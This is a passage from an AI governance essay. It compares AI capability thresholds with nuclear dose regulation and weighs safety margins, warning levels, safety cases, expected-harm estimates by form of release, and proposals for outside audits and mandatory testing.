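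An equivalent for AI would require developers to take cheap precautions even with models below a threshold. For instance, a company that already uses a classifier to block dangerous questions about biological weapons on its flagship model might have to use it on its smaller models too, unless it blocked too many legitimate questions. This would give some protection if a rule-out finding turned out to be wrong. But AI has no counterpart to a radiation dose, so it would be hard for a regulator to prove that a company had done too little, or for a small developer to know when it had done enough.

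#### "Below regulatory concern"

In the same 1990 statement, the NRC tried to create a general exemption for small doses, which it called "below regulatory concern". The exemption could have covered slightly contaminated land and equipment, some consumer products, and very low-level waste that would otherwise go to licensed disposal sites. The most exposed group of people could receive an average of up to 10 millirem a year from each exempt practice, or 1 millirem if the practice would spread radioactive material widely, as consumer products do. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose.)

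The NRC based these figures on risks that people already accept. Someone in Denver receives 60 to 70 millirem more natural radiation each year than someone in Washington, DC, and a return flight across the country adds about 5 millirem, yet few people consider this when deciding where to live or whether to fly. Under the linear model, 10 millirem a year gives a person a 5-in-a-million yearly risk of fatal cancer, or about 4 in 10,000 over a lifetime. The yearly risk is five times HSE's broadly acceptable figure, while the yearly risk from 1 millirem is half that figure.

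The policy dealt with two problems that AI thresholds mostly don't. The NRC would not let companies qualify by deliberately diluting radioactive material or splitting it into smaller amounts. It also planned to consider the combined exposure from several exempt practices. AI developers judge models one at a time, and nobody adds up how much help an attacker could get from ten models, each below a threshold.

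Public concern led the NRC to start talks with the affected groups in early 1991 and to suspend the exemption policy completely that July, as the agency recounted when it formally withdrew the policy (NRC, 1993). The talks ended in December because the NRC could not get all the groups to take part, and Congress revoked the policy in the Energy Policy Act of 1992. But Congress let the NRC keep its power to exempt materials case by case, which the agency and its predecessor had used since the 1960s.

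Congress rejected a general permitted zone but left individual exemptions in place. The NRC had published its reasoning and numbers in detail, yet the public still did not accept small radiation doses. This is one case from another field, but it counts against the idea that publishing a threshold automatically reassures people.

#### The plan to drop ALARA

The US may soon abandon the duty to reduce radiation doses below the limit. McDermott (2026) reported in July, in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, that the NRC had proposed dropping ALARA while keeping its dose limits. The agency would instead take a "graded approach", requiring more rigorous protection as workers' doses approach the limits. The Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the change would remove ambiguity and that he expected it to help companies building new, smaller reactors move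 faster. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule*, reported that the agency was still preparing in late August to abandon the rule.

If the NRC goes ahead, researchers will have an unusually good test of the license claim, because the limits will stay the same and only the duty below them will change. If average doses at existing plants rise toward the limits, operators will have treated the limit as permission once nothing else held them back. If doses stay low, it must be mainly habit or other pressures that keep them there, as may be the case at the paper mills that discharge far less than their permits allow.

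### Margins and warning levels

The simplest way to narrow the range of AI models permitted below a threshold is to add a safety margin, so that stronger duties apply before a model becomes dangerous. Suppose tests show that a model would need at least six times more effective compute to reach a dangerous capability, and the developer tests again after every fourfold increase. That leaves a factor of 1.5 to spare. If better fine-tuning in the meantime is worth a further doubling, the total increase by the next test is eightfold, which is more than the margin allows.

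Frequent testing helps catch dangerous abilities that emerge over small increases in compute. OpenAI's first framework called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to a forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Another post, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, preferred this to Anthropic's longer interval. It noted that in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, so something dangerous could emerge over a threefold increase or less. A compute margin is reliable only if abilities improve smoothly with compute, and Anthropic gave up its sixfold margin because nobody could calculate one reliably.

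A different approach is to set intermediate warning levels, which are measurable results that each trigger a response the company has chosen in advance. For example, a company might commit to adding classifiers if novices using the model finish a planning task in half the usual time, and to bringing in outside reviewers if experts need to correct fewer than one step in ten. A developer can conclude that a model is below an ordinary threshold by pointing to one missing step in an attack, but partial evidence would be enough to reach a warning level.

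The response a company commits to in advance matters as much as the capability level that triggers it. According to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), when a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds", the company's governance bodies review its response plan. That guarantees that senior people will discuss the model, but they could still decide to do very little.

Anterola and colleagues propose a series of warning levels for cyberattacks. A model crosses the lowest level if it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, given 100 million tokens. In tests published by the end of July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. Under this proposal, both models would have needed stronger safeguards, though only OpenAI had a cyber threshold at the time.

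Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky attempt. But with the type of interval they use, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model can also appear to be below the level through bad luck. If it succeeds 10 percent of the time, it has about a 35 percent chance of failing ten attempts in a row. With 30 attempts, the chance of failing them all falls to about 4 percent.

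Warning levels can also go out of date quickly, and companies can avoid them in the same ways they avoid other thresholds, though they have less to gain each time.

### Reports and safety cases

Anthropic's Risk Reports leave fewer models without further duties because they cover even its weakest public models, as well as internal models that could pose significantly more risk than the public ones. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic must assess both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is the risk its models add to what already exists. If it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the report.

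However, a report doesn't have to reach a reassuring conclusion. Anthropic could publish one that called the industry-wide risk unacceptably high and continue anyway, which Williams and Freund expect would cause much less alarm than a pause. Anthropic's policy guarantees outside review only if a model is extremely capable and the company has heavily redacted the report. A weak model would never meet the first condition, so Anthropic is "grading its own homework", as Williams and Freund put it, for the models this section is about.

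A safety case requires more, because its author has to argue that the risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties that argument to a particular setting, so a case for a restricted service would not justify publishing the weights. A safety case starts with a main claim, such as that offering a model to the public will not create an unacceptable risk, and divides it into smaller claims with evidence for each. For a weak model, one smaller claim might be that the model can't help novices build weapons. A rule-out finding could support that claim, but the safety case would still have to address cyberattacks, loss of control and anything else that could make the main claim false.

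*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied safety cases to decisions about both developing and deploying AI systems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That requirement would cover a model well before anyone tested it for release, whether or not it had crossed a capability threshold. But OpenAI stopped short of calling for full safety cases, which it described as an "aspirational north star" and conceded would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

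Safety cases can fail as the Nimrod's did, when their writers start from the conclusion and look only for support. They also take a lot of work, so requiring a long one for every small model would bring back the problem of scarce expertise. HSE's approach suggests a compromise in which the case for a weak model could rely mostly on standard precautions, and would need more specific evidence as the risk increased.

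### Expected harm and the form of release

Capability thresholds don't depend on how a developer releases a model, but the expected-harm method of Anterola and colleagues does. For each type of attack, it multiplies attempts, chance of success and damage, subtracts the harm that would occur without AI, and scales the result by an exposure factor for the form of release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals without AI make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against mid-sized companies. They succeed 10 percent of the time and cause $2 million in damage each time, for an expected harm of $200 million. With a new model available to the public, they make 1,500 attempts and succeed 20 percent of the time, so the expected harm is $600 million. The model adds $400 million a year, but a regulator has decided to accept no more than $100 million.

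| Form of release (all figures invented) | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service for vetted customers | 0.05 | $20 million | Yes |
| Public service with filters | 0.5 | $200 million | No |
| Public service without filters | 1 | $400 million | No |
| Open weights | 2 | $800 million | No |

The same model could pass as a restricted service but fail if its weights were released openly. The regulator would accept exposure of up to 25 percent here, which is the limit divided by the harm from public access. The developer would have to show that its safeguards kept exposure below that level.

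A weaker model might add only $60 million of harm a year as a public service, which is within the limit. As open weights, it would add $120 million, which exceeds the limit and is six times the harm from the stronger model in restricted use. A framework with only a capability threshold could easily allow the weaker model in either form while requiring extra safeguards for the stronger one.

The exposure factor has parts that an auditor could check. Anterola and colleagues multiply the share of attackers who get access, the share of the model's ability that survives its safeguards, how much they can use it, and the chance that they escape detection. They add an amount for leaks, such as stolen weights. In the example, values of 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.02, and leaks add 0.03, for a total of 0.05. Even perfect customer checks couldn't bring this total below 0.03, so the developer would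 gain most by preventing leaks.

Using one factor for all attackers can also be misleading. In the researchers' illustrative figures, vetting leaves exposure to low-skilled criminals at 0.1 percent of the public level, but exposure to state-level attackers at 9 percent, because spies are better at posing as legitimate customers. A restricted service might therefore protect well against common fraud but poorly against sabotage of a power grid.

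#### What the published estimates can support

Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview. They estimated that the model would add $67.9 billion in harm a year as a public service, $135.8 billion as open weights and $0.32 billion as a service for vetted users. Their reference point was $1 billion a year. They took the figure from California's definition of a catastrophe, though the law applies it to a single incident rather than a year's total. To meet that reference point, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 percent of the public level.

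These figures are much too uncertain to base a release decision on, as the researchers say. They started from an estimate of $500 billion in cybercrime a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They had no measurements for the exposure factors, and they assumed that AI gives defenders no benefit. Two of their methods for estimating the chance that a model completes an attack on a company network gave 60 percent and 8.4 percent.

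A bigger problem is that the calculation would rule out almost every model. About 73 percent of the estimated harm comes from phishing, common malware and similar low-skill crime. A model that never completed the simulated network attack would still add about $49.9 billion in harm a year if offered as a public service, nearly 50 times the reference point, despite being below the researchers' own lowest warning level. Either that warning level is far too high, or the reference point and the assumptions behind the estimate are unrealistic. The second explanation seems more likely, since the result depends on guesses such as a 20 percent increase in phishing attempts.

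The researchers did not try to calculate a total for biological weapons because there is too little evidence about how much AI helps at each stage. A yearly average also leaves out how easily a developer can correct a mistake. A developer can add safeguards to a restricted service the next day but can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The method is therefore more useful for organizing an argument than for setting a pass mark. It requires a developer to state who will have access and how it knows its safeguards work. The developer holds much of the evidence, such as how often customer checks fail, and Anterola and colleagues note that no oversight body can yet compel companies to provide it for a shared standard.

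### Outside audits and mandatory testing

An outside auditor could check that evidence, but only if it has the authority to question the developer's standards. Illinois's auditors will check only whether a developer followed its own framework. Anthropic proposed a broader federal system in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that developers would have to hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them and publish a risk report at least every six months. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator.

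Assigning evaluators would avoid one weakness of credit ratings, which is that bond issuers could choose which agency to pay. But it wouldn't create evaluators with the necessary skills or determine what they should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a proposal by OpenAI. It argues that OpenAI specified the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the system would depend on.

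Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. According to Amodei, Anthropic had begun working with some by November 2026. Embedded evaluators could examine models that a company had not yet tested against a threshold or never meant to release. That might have helped before the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was not monitoring every test run. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions, and their findings protect the public only if the evaluators can report them to someone outside the company.

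Amodei's November proposal would put risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators into law. In a June essay, he had compared his proposed testing to the way the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Frontier models would have to go through technical tests and audits, and a model that did not meet high safety standards could not go on sale, or would have to come off the market.

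Testing of this kind would replace the informal license with a formal one. A model that passed could go on sale, much like a certified aircraft, but the company that built it would no longer be the one giving permission. That would be a large improvement if the tests were good. If they missed as many dangers as some current evaluations may, official approval would make the mistake more harmful, because customers and courts would probably trust it more than a company's own finding. Tests before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during training or internal use, which is why Amodei's other measures matter.

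Even with mandatory testing, the government would have to decide which models count as "frontier". Models below that line would be exempt, so the threshold for permitted deployment would move but still exist. Exempting these models is defensible if they are clearly weaker than ones that people have used safely for years, which is roughly the test in METR's template.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry design its own regulation. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious reason to favor tests that it can already pass and its smaller rivals can't afford. This is a good reason for someone else to set the pass mark, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

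Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The wait would apply whether or not tests had found a dangerous ability, so evaluators would have time to look for dangers that nobody had thought to test for. But someone would have to define "much stronger", and a developer could avoid the wait by releasing two modest improvements instead of one large one.
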